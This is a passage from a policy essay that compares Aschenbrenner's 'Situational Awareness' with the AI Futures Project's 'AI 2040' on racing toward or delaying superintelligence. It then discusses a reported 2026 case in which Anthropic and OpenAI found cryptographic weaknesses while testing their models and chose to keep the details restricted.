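Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues that the United States and its allies should deliberately seek a decisive lead in AI, because he fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence could rule permanently. Under his proposal, the American government would take charge of AI development and guard the laboratories' secrets much more closely. He also thinks a big lead would be safer, because a leader that is a year or two ahead, rather than two months, can spend some of that time making its AI safe.

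He does not want America to govern the world. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other rivals a deal. America would stay out of their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept limits on who may build it. On the enforcement reading, this would create a singleton. China would also have to trust America to keep its promise, since the offer would come only after China had lost the ability to punish America for breaking it.

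AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends nearly the opposite. Kokotajlo, who runs the organization, thinks superintelligence is probably only a few years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario of what he and his co-authors think governments should do about it. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, partly by forbidding the rapid progress that could come from automating AI research. Lawfare says the two countries adopt "tremendous transparency" about their research to prevent a race. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time without worrying that the other will cut corners.

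Transparency matters because a leader can pull ahead by hoarding discoveries, as in Kokotajlo's 2019 model, and nobody has a hoard if everybody publishes everything. A country with more chips could still move faster, and a secret project could use the published research without contributing to it. But a secret project with, say, 100,000 chips would gain little if the open projects were much larger. The same project could be far more dangerous if governments had dismantled the chip industry, because there might be no larger projects to keep up with it.

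Aschenbrenner thought treaties to slow AI would be unstable, because breaking out of them would be easy and the reward would be enormous. That is a serious problem for *AI 2040*, which depends on both countries noticing a violation early. But his own plan depends on the winner keeping its word once nobody can force it to. If the plan in *AI 2040* failed, the two countries would at least start from similar positions, so a cheater would still need time to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

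The two countries would probably have to make other countries follow the rules too. If they always enforced the rules together, they would look like a singleton with two members. But if either could leave or block the other, the world would still have at least two independent authorities at the top.

### Keeping a discovery secret

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about a real case of restraint. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

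This is far below either threshold. The companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and newer encryption standards that don't share them already exist. Breaking some of the internet's codes would not let a company defeat an army, let alone govern a country. The companies also gave up fairly little by holding back, since exploiting the weaknesses would probably have been a crime and both rely on the same internet as everyone else.

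Anthropic and OpenAI were less willing to stop looking for weaknesses. The National Security Agency, the US government's codemaking and codebreaking agency, asked them to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to be continuing. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The second argument is plausible, since the two companies found weaknesses independently. But a leader in a race to superintelligence could make the same argument to justify gaining a power it said it would never use.

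Outsiders can't verify most of this restraint because the companies have kept the details secret. But outsiders can see that both companies are urging everyone to move to the new standards and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Once everyone has moved, the weaknesses will be of little use against new messages, whoever knows about them.
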